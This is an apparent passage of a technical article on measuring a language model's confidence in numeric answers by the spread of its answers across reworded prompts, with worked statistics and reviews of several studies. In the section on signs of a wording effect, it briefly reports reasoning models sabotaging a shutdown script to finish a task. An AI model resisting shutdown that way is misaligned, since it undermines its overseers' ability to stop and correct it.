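A single extra zero in one answer can dominate the CV. The answers 1000, 1000 and 10,000 have a mean of 4000, a standard deviation of 4243 and a CV of 1.06. If the odd answer is instead ten times too low, at 100, the CV is 0.61. The low answer has less effect because it can't fall below zero. The high answer raises the standard deviation faster than the mean.

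Adding a few more wordings may make things worse. If nine answers are 1000 and the tenth is 10,000, the CV rises to 1.42. Arachchige and colleagues show that an outlier's influence on the CV has no limit as it moves away from the other values. Their result concerns a small amount of contamination in a whole distribution. In a small set of answers, the CV's ceiling limits the outlier's effect, but the ceiling for three answers is 1.41, which is already very high.

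### Substitutes

Other statistics avoid some of these problems. The table shows their values for five sets of five answers. All standard deviations use the population formula. The third set matches the first except for an extra zero in its last answer, 1100 km. In the formulas, m is the median, MAD is the median distance of the answers from m, and Q₁ and Q₃ are the quartiles, which here are the second- and fourth-smallest answers.

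| Statistic | 900, 950, 1000, 1050, 1100 km | 500, 750, 1000, 1250, 1500 km | 900, 950, 1000, 1050, 11,000 km | Years 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975, 2000 | Atomic numbers 40, 41, 41, 41, 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV, σ/x̄ | 0.071 | 0.35 | 1.35 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation of ln x | 0.071 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Median-based spread, 1.4826 × MAD/m | 0.074 | 0.37 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0 |
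| Interquartile ratio, 0.75 × (Q₃ − Q₁)/m | 0.075 | 0.38 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Plain standard deviation, σ | 71 km | 354 km | 4010 km | 35 years | 0.4 |
| Share equal to the commonest answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

**Logarithms.** The standard deviation of the logarithms suits positive quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, such as populations and follower counts. It treats an answer ten times too high the same as one ten times too low, so the sets (1,000, 1,000, 10,000) and (1,000, 1,000, 100) both give 1.09. Lehmann and colleagues use logarithms elsewhere in their study to focus on orders of magnitude, but they calculate the CV from the raw numbers.

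If the answers are lognormal and the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is s, then, as NIST's page gives it,

CV = √(e^(s²) − 1)

When s is small, e^(s²) − 1 is close to s², so the two measures nearly agree. An s of 0.1 corresponds to a CV of 0.10, and an s of 0.5 to a CV of 0.53. The CV then grows much faster than s, reaching 1.31 when s is 1 and 7.32 when s is 2. The CV of three answers can't reach 7.32 because its ceiling is 1.41, but the standard deviation of the logarithms has no ceiling and can reflect doubt that large.

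Zero has no logarithm, so this measure can't handle a bell pepper's Scoville rating or a refusal entered as 0. It also doesn't fix the coefficient's problem with calendar years, as the table shows.

**Medians and quartiles.** A single outlier hardly changes the median-based spread or the interquartile ratio, and the extra zero in the table doesn't change either. The factors 1.4826 and 0.75 make them roughly equal to the CV when the data are normal, but they can differ greatly from it for other distributions. Arachchige and colleagues calculate that a lognormal distribution with s = 2 has an interquartile ratio of 2.70, a median-based spread of 1.33 and a CV of 7.32. An older alternative, (Q₃ − Q₁)/(Q₃ + Q₁), is on a different scale and gives 0.05 for the first set in the table and 0.25 for the second.

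The coefficient of dispersion, which NIST also offers as an alternative to the CV, is the average distance from the median divided by the median. Although it uses the median, it is still sensitive to outliers because it averages the distances. For the set with the extra zero, it is 2.04, even higher than the CV.

Ignoring an outlier helps only if the outlier comes from misreading the model's reply. If the model did give 11,000 km for one wording, that answer is evidence of doubt, and a confidence measure should not hide it. The researcher should check the reply before choosing a statistic that ignores outliers.

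These measures also need more than three answers. The median-based spread is 0 whenever more than half the answers are identical, so 1000, 1000 and 10,000 would count as complete agreement. The interquartile ratio, by contrast, is too high for these answers. With three answers, common software places the upper quartile halfway between the middle answer and the highest, here at 5500, which gives a ratio of 3.4. Five answers are enough to keep one outlier from distorting the result, and ten would be safer.

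For calendar years and temperatures in Celsius, it is better to report the plain standard deviation, without dividing by the mean. A standard deviation of 35 years for a building's date is easy to understand, and it stays the same if the question asks for the building's age instead, but it can't be compared with a standard deviation of 354 km. To put dates and distances on one scale, a researcher could divide each standard deviation by an error that would matter in practice, such as 10 years for a building's date or 50 km for a river's length, as long as those values are fixed in advance.

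**Share of identical answers.** For numbers that identify something, such as atomic numbers and postcodes, a better measure is the share of answers equal to the most common one. An answer of 40 for niobium is close to the correct 41, but it identifies a different element, zirconium. In the table's last column this share is 80%, which shows the disagreement much more clearly than a CV of 0.010. For measured quantities the share discards too much information, since it is 20% both for answers between 900 and 1100 km and for answers between 500 and 1500 km.

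A study with several kinds of quantity can use a different statistic for each. In Lehmann and colleagues' lists, the share of identical answers would suit elements, and the standard deviation of logarithms would suit city populations. The two scales are not comparable, but the AUROC depends only on ranking, so a researcher can calculate it within each list and average the results.

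## Separating sensitivity to wording from doubt about the number

A high CV may mean that a model is uncertain about the number, or that it gives a steady answer to each wording but the answers differ between wordings. Running each wording several times with random sampling helps to tell these cases apart.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a researcher puts a question to a model in T templates and asks each one R times. Let xₜᵣ be the r-th answer to template t, x̄ₜ the mean answer to that template, and x̄ the mean of all the answers. The distance of an answer from the overall mean has two parts:

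xₜᵣ − x̄ = (xₜᵣ − x̄ₜ) + (x̄ₜ − x̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross product, 2(xₜᵣ − x̄ₜ)(x̄ₜ − x̄). Within a template, x̄ₜ − x̄ is constant and the distances xₜᵣ − x̄ₜ add up to zero, so the cross products cancel. Averaging over all TR answers leaves

total variance = mean of the variances within templates + variance of the template means

This is the law of total variance. The part within templates is the sampling variance, and the part between their means is the wording variance. Here are two models with the same CV for the length of a river:

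| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answers to the three templates | 900, 1000, 1100 km | 1000, 1000, 1000 km |
| Sampling variance (within each template) | 400 | 7067 |
| Wording variance | 6667 | 0 |
| Total variance | 7067 | 7067 |
| CV | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Share of the variance due to wording | 94% | 0% |

Model A's answers to any one template have a standard deviation of only 20 km, so someone who always used the same template would not notice a problem. But if the templates are equivalent, at most one of the three means can be right. Model B's uncertainty is the same however the question is phrased.

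### Why one answer per wording is not enough

A researcher who samples one answer per template might get 915, 990 and 1108 km, which either model could easily have produced. If the answers to each template are roughly normally distributed, two answers to the same template differ by about 23 km on average for Model A and 95 km for Model B, so even one repeat of each template helps tell the models apart.

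A few repeats still leave some sampling noise in the template means. With four answers per template, Model B's means have a variance of 7067/4, or 1767. That is a standard deviation of 42 km from chance alone. The researcher can correct for this by calculating both variances with the sample formula and subtracting:

wording variance ≈ variance of the template means − (mean variance within templates)/R

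For one river and three templates, the result is very imprecise and can be negative. An average over many rivers is more useful, and keeping the negative values avoids biasing it upwards.

*Brittlebench* (2026) uses the law of total variance to split the variance in benchmark results, and treats the component due to wording as an upper bound because random generation can add to it. Random generation can add a lot. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated sampling accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, and the prompt accounted for 36.4%. For the number of ideas, sampling accounted for 33.7% of the variance and the prompt for 4.2%. An experiment with one answer per prompt could therefore have greatly exaggerated the effect of prompts on the number of ideas.

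Greedy decoding removes the randomness but doesn't solve the problem. Model B's most probable answer is likely close to 1000 km for every template, so its greedy answers would have a CV near 0 even though it is very unsure. Model A's greedy answers would still be about 900, 1000 and 1100 km.

Greedy decoding can also make doubt look like a wording effect. Suppose a model gives 1000 km a probability of 0.51 and 1400 km a probability of 0.49 under one wording, and another wording swaps these probabilities. The greedy answers are 1000 and 1400 km, with a CV of 0.17, and all the variance is between wordings. With random sampling, the mean answers are 1196 and 1204 km. The wording variance is 16 and the sampling variance is 39,984, so wording accounts for 0.04% of the total.

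Some studies measure the two kinds of variation in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports one standard deviation for ten random seeds with a fixed prompt and another for 30 prompts at temperature zero. Bao and colleagues collect seven answers to reworded questions and seven more to the original question at a temperature of 0.7. This takes fewer queries than repeating every wording, but the two figures don't add up to a total variance, and the repeats measure the model's uncertainty under the original wording only.

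### Dividing a fixed number of answers between paraphrases and repeats

Researchers who can sample a model only a limited number of times have to choose between using more wordings and repeating each wording more often. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice. The paper treats prompt sensitivity as a generalisation error. The answer to a question depends on its meaning, but a model learns from particular sequences of words and may overfit to them. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" should produce the same distribution of answers. If they don't, no single phrasing shows how unsure the model is about the question itself, so Cox and colleagues average the distributions over several paraphrases.

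Their answers are text, so they can't take the variance directly. They convert each answer into an embedding and add up the variances of all its coordinates. The law of total variance applies to each coordinate, so the sum splits into a part between paraphrases and a part within them. This has an advantage over entropy, which requires sorting answers into separate classes and ignores partial similarity. (Numbers need no embedding, because the distance between 1000 and 1010 km is already known.)

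The test used the first 1,000 validation questions from each of two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 1, Cox and colleagues divided 6 or 12 answers per question between paraphrases and repeats. They then measured how well the total variance separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
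|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six paraphrases did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording. When 12 answers were divided among paraphrases, four paraphrases worked best on TriviaQA and six on Natural Questions, but the results for these two designs differed by about as much as results varied between runs. Cox and colleagues also tried adding irrelevant tokens and changing the system message. Paraphrasing improved the AUROC most and, unlike raising the temperature, didn't reduce accuracy.

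Anyone who only wants to rank answers by reliability, and can draw only a few samples, is therefore better off using a new wording for each one. But a design with one answer per paraphrase cannot separate sensitivity to wording from doubt about the number. Four paraphrases with three answers each look like a good compromise, since they allow that separation and ranked answers about as well as any other division of the samples.

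The two parts of the variance predicted errors almost equally well. In the 4 × 3 design on TriviaQA, the variance between paraphrases had an AUROC of 0.870 on its own, and the variance within them had an AUROC of 0.869. Discarding the variance between paraphrases as noise would therefore remove a useful predictor of errors.

### The prompt sensitivity ratio

Cox and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to wording with the prompt sensitivity ratio, which is the variance between paraphrases divided by the total variance. Even if a model ignores wording, the expected ratio is above 0 because the means of a few answers differ by chance. They give this expected value as 1/R, where R is the number of answers per paraphrase, so it is 16.7% for six answers and 50% for two. This assumes many paraphrases. With only a few, and with every variance calculated by the population formula, the expected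 ratio is (T − 1)/(TR − 1), where T is the number of paraphrases. For two paraphrases with six answers each, that is 9.1%.

Cox and colleagues used the ratio to compare the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, which was trained further on human feedback. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the ratio was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions. The chat model also had the higher ratio in every other design, so they conclude that this further training may make a model overfit to particular phrasings.

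Questions whose answers are all identical can distort this comparison. To avoid dividing by zero, their formula adds a tiny constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. For such questions, both variances are 0, so the ratio is 50%. Suppose a model ignores wording completely, gives identical answers to half the questions, and has a ratio of 16.7% on the rest. Its average ratio would be 33%, almost the same as the base model's on TriviaQA.

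If Cox and colleagues averaged the ratio in this way, the chat model may have scored higher partly because it gave identical answers more often. They cite earlier findings that training on human feedback can narrow a model's range of answers. The gap between the models nearly disappears (52.8% and 53.5% on TriviaQA) in the design with six paraphrases and two answers to each, where the baseline is also 50%.

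The AUROCs are better evidence for their conclusion. On TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, but the base model's only from 0.875 to 0.881. The base model's answers to one wording were already almost as informative as its answers to six.

The share of variance due to wording can also rise when the effect of wording stays the same. If the wording variance is 400 and the sampling variance falls from 1600 to 400, the share rises from 20% to 50%. It is better to report both variances along with the share.

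### "Epistemic" and "aleatoric"

Cox and colleagues call the variance between paraphrases epistemic uncertainty and the variance within them aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty usually means a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing itself, such as the roll of a fair die.

These labels are misleading for stored facts. A river's length isn't random, so if a model's answers vary when someone repeats the same question, it probably doesn't know the length. That is epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense, but the scheme would call all of Model B's doubt aleatoric. Mathematical problems also have fixed answers, and Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found in *SCORE* that repeated answers vary more on harder problems. With a fixed prompt and five random seeds, 85% of predictions on the easiest MATH problems were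 identical across seeds, compared with 29.6% on the hardest.

The labels come from an analogy with Bayesian neural networks, where the epistemic part is the disagreement among different parameter settings that are all plausible given the training data. Cox and colleagues replace the parameter settings with paraphrases. But paraphrasing a question doesn't change the parameters, and disagreement between paraphrases may reflect a quirk of phrasing instead of missing knowledge. Cox and colleagues also offer the names "paraphrase uncertainty" and "sampling uncertainty", which describe the measurements without implying a cause.

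### How large the effect of wording is

Early results suggested that wording matters most when a model is already unsure. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested eight open models on four benchmarks with 12 prompts for each question. Their score is the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. A model that is right with 9 of the 12 prompts, for instance, has 27 such pairs out of 66 and scores 0.41. Models were more robust when they gave the correct answer a higher probability, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence. (Their score misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise a CV.)

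*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) supports this view. It tested whether 36 models recognised the names of 136 entities, using four wordings of the question. Any two wordings gave the same verdict in 90–91% of cases, and the disagreements were concentrated among entities that the models barely recognised or narrowly missed. If numbers behave the same way, much of the variance across wordings reflects weak knowledge, and the CV is a better proxy for confidence than it would be if wording affected every entity equally.

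Other tests of a model's knowledge have the same weakness as the CV, so they can't easily settle a doubtful case. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, examined six methods that decide whether a model knows an answer. One of them asks the model for a confidence score and accepts the answer if the score is above a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, adding extra spaces to the prompt changed this method's verdict on 19% of the questions. Adding one solved example changed it on 36%. Different methods also contradicted each other. For Mistral 7B, the confidence score and a "none of the above" option gave the same verdict on 54% of MMLU questions, but on only 7% of those in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. (Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the request for it, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).)

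Hua and colleagues found that some of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. They also had people check samples of answers to 12 prompt templates, and on 73% of the questions the answers were all right or all wrong. The share was 88% for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because twelve different wrong numbers would count as perfect agreement. Faghih and colleagues counted how often a model was right in every wording, and found that wording had a large effect on SimpleQA even for GPT-4.1.

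Evidence on newer models is encouraging but limited. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and sampled each of its three framings 20 times. It splits the entropy of the answers into a part within framings and a part between them, much as the law of total variance splits variance. Half of the models took a single position on all 20 questions. Whenever a model's answers spread noticeably, the part within framings was several times larger than the part between them. This was also true of models fine-tuned on narrow data such as insecure code. But the questions were mostly about well-known misconceptions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories, and a model that answers these consistently may still give several different lengths for an obscure river.

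Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They split a model's output score into the effects of combinations of input words, then measured how much these effects changed when the prompt changed slightly. Fine-tuning, larger size and worked examples in the prompt all reduced sensitivity. The fine-tuning result appears to contradict Cox and colleagues' finding about Llama 2 Chat, but both could be right because the studies used different measures. Qin and colleagues measured changes in the effects of word combinations, whereas Cox and colleagues measured a share of the variation in answers, which can rise simply because sampling variance falls.

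### Signs of a wording effect

Some patterns in the answers suggest that the wording is responsible for a high CV.

If one template gives higher stadium capacities than the others for nearly every stadium, the cause is probably the template. A model that was merely guessing would guess too high for some stadiums and too low for others. Nalbandyan and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested nine models with ten prompts for multiple-choice questions. One prompt, which began by telling the model to reply with only a single letter, sharply lowered every model's accuracy. They had not designed it to be difficult, and they excluded it from further analysis to avoid exaggerating prompt sensitivity.

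**The answers fall into two clusters.** The Empire State Building is 381 m tall to its roof and about 443 m to the tip of its antenna. Lehmann and colleagues' building templates don't specify which height is meant, so a model could answer 381, 381 and 443 m, with a CV of 0.07, and still be certain of both figures. Two clusters can also come from real doubt, for example if the model has confused two buildings. Running each wording several times helps separate these cases. If each wording produces answers in only one cluster, the wording determines the answer, but if every wording produces both, the model is undecided or the question is ambiguous in every wording.

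**If ambiguous wording caused the spread, a more specific question should remove it.** Asking for the Empire State Building's height "to the roof, excluding antennas" should then bring all the answers to 381 m. If they still differ, the model probably has some doubt about the number. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* describes a similar check on shutdown resistance. Some reasoning models had sabotaged a script that would shut them down before they finished a task, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared in a later experiment, when the models were told that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

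None of these signs is conclusive for one entity with three answers. Only a comparison across many entities can show that a template skews the answers for all of them, and a bug in the program that extracts the numbers can produce the same pattern.

### Subtracting a template's average shift

If a template's answers are consistently higher or lower than those from other templates, a researcher can estimate the shift and remove it. This works best on the logarithms of the answers, because such shifts are often proportional. A template that raises answers by 20% adds 100 km to a river length of 500 km and 1000 km to one of 5000 km, but adds ln 1.2, or about 0.182, to the logarithm of both.

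Let xₑₜ be the answer for entity e with template t. The method assumes that

ln xₑₜ = aₑ + bₜ + rₑₜ

Here aₑ is the entity's average log answer, bₜ is the template's shift, and rₑₜ is the remainder. To estimate bₜ, the researcher subtracts each entity's average log answer from its log answer to template t, then averages these differences over all entities. Dividing every answer to template t by e^(bₜ) removes the shift.

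Suppose that over a thousand rivers, templates 1 and 2 agree on average and template 3 gives answers 20% higher. The average of the three logarithms is then 0.182/3, or 0.061, above the first two, so the shifts are −0.061, −0.061 and +0.122. The correction multiplies the answers to templates 1 and 2 by 1.063 and those to template 3 by 0.886. Its effect differs from river to river:

| River | Original answers (km) | CV | Corrected answers (km) | CV |
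|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500, 500, 600 | 0.09 | 531, 531, 531 | 0 |
| Q | 1000, 1500, 1200 | 0.17 | 1063, 1594, 1063 | 0.20 |
| R | 2000, 2000, 2000 | 0 | 2125, 2125, 1771 | 0.08 |

For river P, the wording explained the whole spread, so the original CV wrongly indicated low confidence in the length. River Q's CV rises slightly because the shift had been hiding part of the disagreement. The correction can also create false spread, as it did for river R, where the model gave the same length three times, perhaps because it has learned that river's length well.

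The correction is therefore safe only if the shift is about the same for every entity. A researcher can check this by estimating the shift separately for famous and obscure rivers. If it appears only among the obscure ones, the researcher should leave the answers uncorrected, because being swayed by the template is then itself a sign of doubt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) allows for such differences by including interactions in its variance model. Here, the interaction is the part of a template's effect that varies from entity to entity. Subtracting an average shift doesn't remove it, so it remains in rₑₜ along with the sampling noise.

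The shifts need separate estimates for each model and attribute. Missing answers entered as 0 must be removed first, and a median is safer than a mean if a few answers are wrong by a factor of ten. The correction also can't identify the accurate template. It moves the answers from all templates towards their common average, so if template 3 were accurate, river P's corrected length of 531 km would be further from the truth than the original 600 km.

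When the number shifts because the paraphrases differ in meaning, as when one asks about seats and another about spectators, it is better to rewrite the template and ask again.

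## Testing whether the spread predicts error

A high CV is a useful warning only if the numbers it flags tend to be less accurate than the rest. To test this, a researcher can ask a model for quantities with known values and compare the CVs with the errors. Lehmann and colleagues calculated both, but they did so to learn when a model relies on its own numbers to compare two things.

### What the original study found

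Larger models tended to have lower CVs and somewhat more accurate numbers, but accuracy didn't always increase with size. For instance, numbers from Mistral 7B and Llama3 8B put pairs of entities in the right order more often than those from some much larger models. A difference between models also doesn't help anyone decide which of a single model's numbers to trust.

The more relevant result comes from the comparison questions themselves. For each one, Lehmann and colleagues compared the model's choice with two predictions. One was the choice that the model's own numbers implied. The other came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicted the choice from surface cues such as popularity. This gave four cases:

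| | Choice agrees with the model's numbers | Choice agrees with the surface cues |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | yes | no |
| Case 2 | yes | yes |
| Case 3 | no | yes |
| Case 4 | no | no |

Case 1 suggests that the model used its numbers, and Case 3 suggests that it followed the cues. The other two cases don't distinguish between these explanations, so the CV analysis covered only Cases 1 and 3.

Each comparison involves two entities, so there are two CVs. Lehmann and colleagues took the logarithm of each and averaged them. For rivers with CVs of 0.02 and 0.08, the average is the logarithm of 0.04. They then measured the difference between the cases with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by a typical standard deviation within the groups:

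d = (μ₁ − μ₃) / √((s₁² + s₃²)/2)

Here μ₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of log CV in Case 1, and μ₃ and s₃ are those in Case 3. If the means are −3.0 and −2.5 (CVs of about 0.05 and 0.08) and both standard deviations are 1, then d is −0.5. The minus sign means that the CV is higher in Case 3.

The real CVs did tend to be much higher in Case 3, most clearly in the largest models. The errors in the numbers followed the same pattern. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that falling back on surface cues may be rational when the numbers are this noisy, but they call the analysis descriptive and make no causal claim.

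This supports using the CV as a measure of confidence, because models were less likely to act on a number when its CV was high. It is weaker evidence that the CV predicts error. With only two options, a wrong choice in Case 3 means that the model's numbers ranked the options correctly. For the Qwen3 models without reasoning, fewer than half of the Case 3 choices were correct, so their numbers gave the right order more than half the time, even though CVs tended to be high in this group.

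The CV and the error are both higher in Case 3, but that doesn't mean they rise together. If each had a d of −0.5 and the two cases were equally common, each would have a correlation of about 0.24 with the case. The correlation between the CV and the error could then be anything from −0.88 to 1. A positive correlation seems much more likely than a negative one, but someone has to measure it.

Noise in the numbers could also produce part of the result. Suppose a model can usually pick the longer of two rivers but gives unstable figures for their lengths. Some of those figures will imply the wrong order, so a correct choice will contradict them. If that choice also agrees with the surface cues, the comparison counts as Case 3, even though the model never switched strategies. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem elsewhere in their study, where noisy numbers might put some comparisons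 in the wrong group.

The paper also doesn't explain how the analysis handled CVs of 0, which have no logarithm. Dropping them would remove the entities for which the model gave the same number every time, which are the most informative for a measure of confidence. Adding a small constant to every CV would keep them, but the result would depend heavily on the constant. For two rivers with CVs of 0 and 0.08, adding 0.001 gives an average log CV of −4.7, whereas adding 0.000001 gives −8.2. The choice probably matters most for the largest models, because they are likely to have the most CVs of 0. A rank-based test avoids the problem because it needs no logarithms.

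### Evidence from other measures of disagreement

Several studies have tested whether disagreement between a model's answers predicts mistakes, although with measures other than the CV. Portillo Wightman and colleagues and Gao and colleagues reported the early results. Song and colleagues later combined paraphrases with repeated sampling. In *When Models Hesitate* (2026), Arana, Carandang and colleagues asked each question five times in the same words.

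| Study | Source of the disagreement | Type of answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portillo Wightman and colleagues | Different prompts | Multiple choice | Better calibration than the token probability of one answer |
| Gao and colleagues | Changed prompts and temperatures | Yes or no, short text, summaries | Calibration error about 50% lower on average |
| Song and colleagues | Nine paraphrases, with repeats | Short text, multiple choice, numbers | AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79, and 0.695 for the numbers |
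| Arana and colleagues | Repeats of one prompt | Numbers, multiple choice, pass or fail | AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80 by model, and 0.68 for the numbers |

Portillo Wightman and colleagues tested three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They used prompts written by people and then added machine-written ones. The extra prompts allowed finer gradations of confidence, because with three prompts the largest group of matching answers can contain only one, two or three answers.

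Gao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4. Their confidence score is the average similarity between the answer to the original prompt and the answers to the altered ones. To test it, they sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, a measure called expected calibration error. On a summarisation task, GPT-3's calibration error was 0.393 with repeated sampling of the original prompt and 0.214 with their method. Sampling more than about five answers added little benefit.

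The method often changed the temperature as well as the wording, so the improvement can't be credited to paraphrasing alone. Calibration error can also fall because a method produces fewer extreme scores, even if it gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But that doesn't explain all of the improvement here, because in most tests the method's score also had the highest correlation with accuracy.

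Paraphrasing can expose a mistake, as it did with a question about the ages of Jay-Z and Kendrick Lamar. GPT-3 wrongly answered "No" to the original wording, with a probability of 92%. Two of four paraphrases changed the answer to "Yes", which lowered the confidence score to 0.50. The "likely" and "possible" versions changed the question's meaning, but the two paraphrases that kept it still produced one "Yes" and one "No".

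Song and colleagues come closest to testing paraphrase spread on numbers. One of their five datasets was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numeric answers. They asked GPT-3.5 each question in its original wording and in nine paraphrases, several times each. They then used the similarities among the questions and among the answers to calculate how varied the questions behind a given answer could be. On GSM8K, this score had an AUROC of 0.695, with a margin of about 0.05. Using only one answer per wording made little difference on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.677, but cut it from 0.780 to 0.604 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

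They also found that more varied rewordings gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on the datasets where they compared the two, for both models tested. This is surprising because the varied rewordings were often inaccurate. One replaced "golfer" with "driver" in a question about the winner of two golf championships, though the rest of the question still made clear who was meant. An inaccurate rewording is more likely to change the answer when the question is about a quantity.

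The answers in GSM8K are numbers, but the score compares them as text, so unlike the CV it doesn't measure how far apart they are. The task also differs from recalling a fact. A school mathematics problem has to be worked out, and a slip in one step can produce almost any number, whereas a model that recalls a river's length imperfectly is more likely to give a number close to the true one.

Arana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered 130 questions, 50 of them from GSM8K, which gave 520 sets of five answers. They used the most common answer as the model's final answer and measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five answers agree and highest when all are different:

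entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the five answers equal to a. Entropy depends only on these shares, so four answers of 26 and one of 27 have the same entropy as four answers of 26 and one of 2600. The CV is 0.015 for the first set and 1.90 for the second.

The final answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5%) when all five answers agreed, and in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%) when there was any disagreement. Rejecting every answer with any disagreement would reduce the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5% but discard 19% of the answers. The 40 errors would remain because the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

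These figures are weaker evidence about numbers than they seem. According to their accuracy scores, the models got only 12 of the 200 final answers on GSM8K wrong, so the AUROC of 0.68 for numbers depends on those 12 mistakes.

Cox and colleagues' earlier results on factual questions favoured new wordings over repeats of one wording, so a paraphrase measure might have done better here. But none of these studies calculated a CV or compared how far apart a model's numbers were with how far they were from the truth. The studies make it plausible that a high CV predicts error, with an AUROC of perhaps 0.7 to 0.8, but only a test on a particular model and quantity can show whether it does.

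### Setting up a direct test

The test needs entities with known values, ideally several hundred of the same kind. They should be about as obscure as those the measure will be used on. Lehmann and colleagues chose the most popular entities in each category, so a result from their river list might not hold for small tributaries. The templates, model and decoding settings should also match the intended use, because each can change the CV.

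The researcher next has to decide which of the model's answers to score. The median is a good choice because one extreme answer can't change it much. If users will only see the answer to one template, scoring that answer makes more sense. Picking the answer closest to the truth would invalidate the test.

The error should be relative, so that an error of 50 km counts more for a short river than for a long one. Lehmann and colleagues use a symmetric version, which divides the absolute difference between the answer and the true value by the average of the two. For example, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg, which is 49 km long, and 76 km for the Krka, which is 73 km long. The symmetric errors are 71/84.5 = 0.84 and 3/74.5 = 0.04.

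Dividing by the true value alone is simpler, and gives 145% and 4% for these rivers. But the error of an underestimate then can't exceed 100%, while the error of an overestimate has no limit. For a 1000 km river, the simple error is 60% for an answer of 400 km and 100% for an answer of 2000 km. The symmetric error is instead larger for the 400 km answer, at 86%, than for the 2000 km answer, at 67%. The two versions nearly agree when errors are small.

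Three statistics then answer slightly different questions:

- **Rank correlation** shows whether the error tends to rise with the CV. It is 1 if the two put the entities in exactly the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.
- **AUROC** shows how well the CV separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. This requires a threshold, such as an error above 10%.
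- **The error that remains after discarding the fifth of answers with the highest CVs** shows how much a user would gain by ignoring the least stable numbers.

### A worked example

The ten rivers in this table are invented. The error is the absolute difference between the median answer and the true length, divided by the true length.

| River | True length (km) | Answers (km) | CV | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
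| A | 1000 | 1000, 1000, 1000 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 500 | 500, 510, 520 | 0.016 | 2% |
| C | 800 | 580, 600, 620 | 0.027 | 25% |
| D | 2000 | 1900, 1980, 2060 | 0.033 | 1% |
| E | 300 | 300, 315, 330 | 0.039 | 5% |
| F | 1500 | 1280, 1380, 1480 | 0.059 | 8% |
| G | 400 | 400, 460, 520 | 0.107 | 15% |
| H | 1000 | 850, 1030, 1210 | 0.143 | 3% |
| I | 600 | 600, 840, 1080 | 0.233 | 40% |
| J | 250 | 250, 500, 750 | 0.408 | 100% |

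**Rank correlation.** The table lists the rivers from the lowest CV to the highest. From the smallest error to the largest, the order is A, D, B, H, E, F, G, C, I, J. Six rivers have the same place in both orders. River B moves by one place, D by two, H by four and C by five. If D is the number of places a river moves and n is the number of rivers, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 25) / (10 × 99) = 0.72

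**AUROC.** The answers for rivers C, G, I and J have errors above 10% and count as wrong. Pairing each of them with each of the six right answers gives 24 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher CV in 19 of these (two of the six pairs with C, five of the six with G, and all twelve with I or J), so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, so others are worth trying. Here the AUROC is 0.80 with a threshold of 5% and 0.76 with one of 20%.

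Discarding the fifth of the rivers with the highest CVs, I and J, lowers the average error from 19.9% to 7.4%. Discarding two rivers at random would leave it at 19.9% on average. River J accounts for half of the original average, so the researcher should also report the share of answers with errors above 10%, which falls by a smaller proportion, from 40% to 25%.

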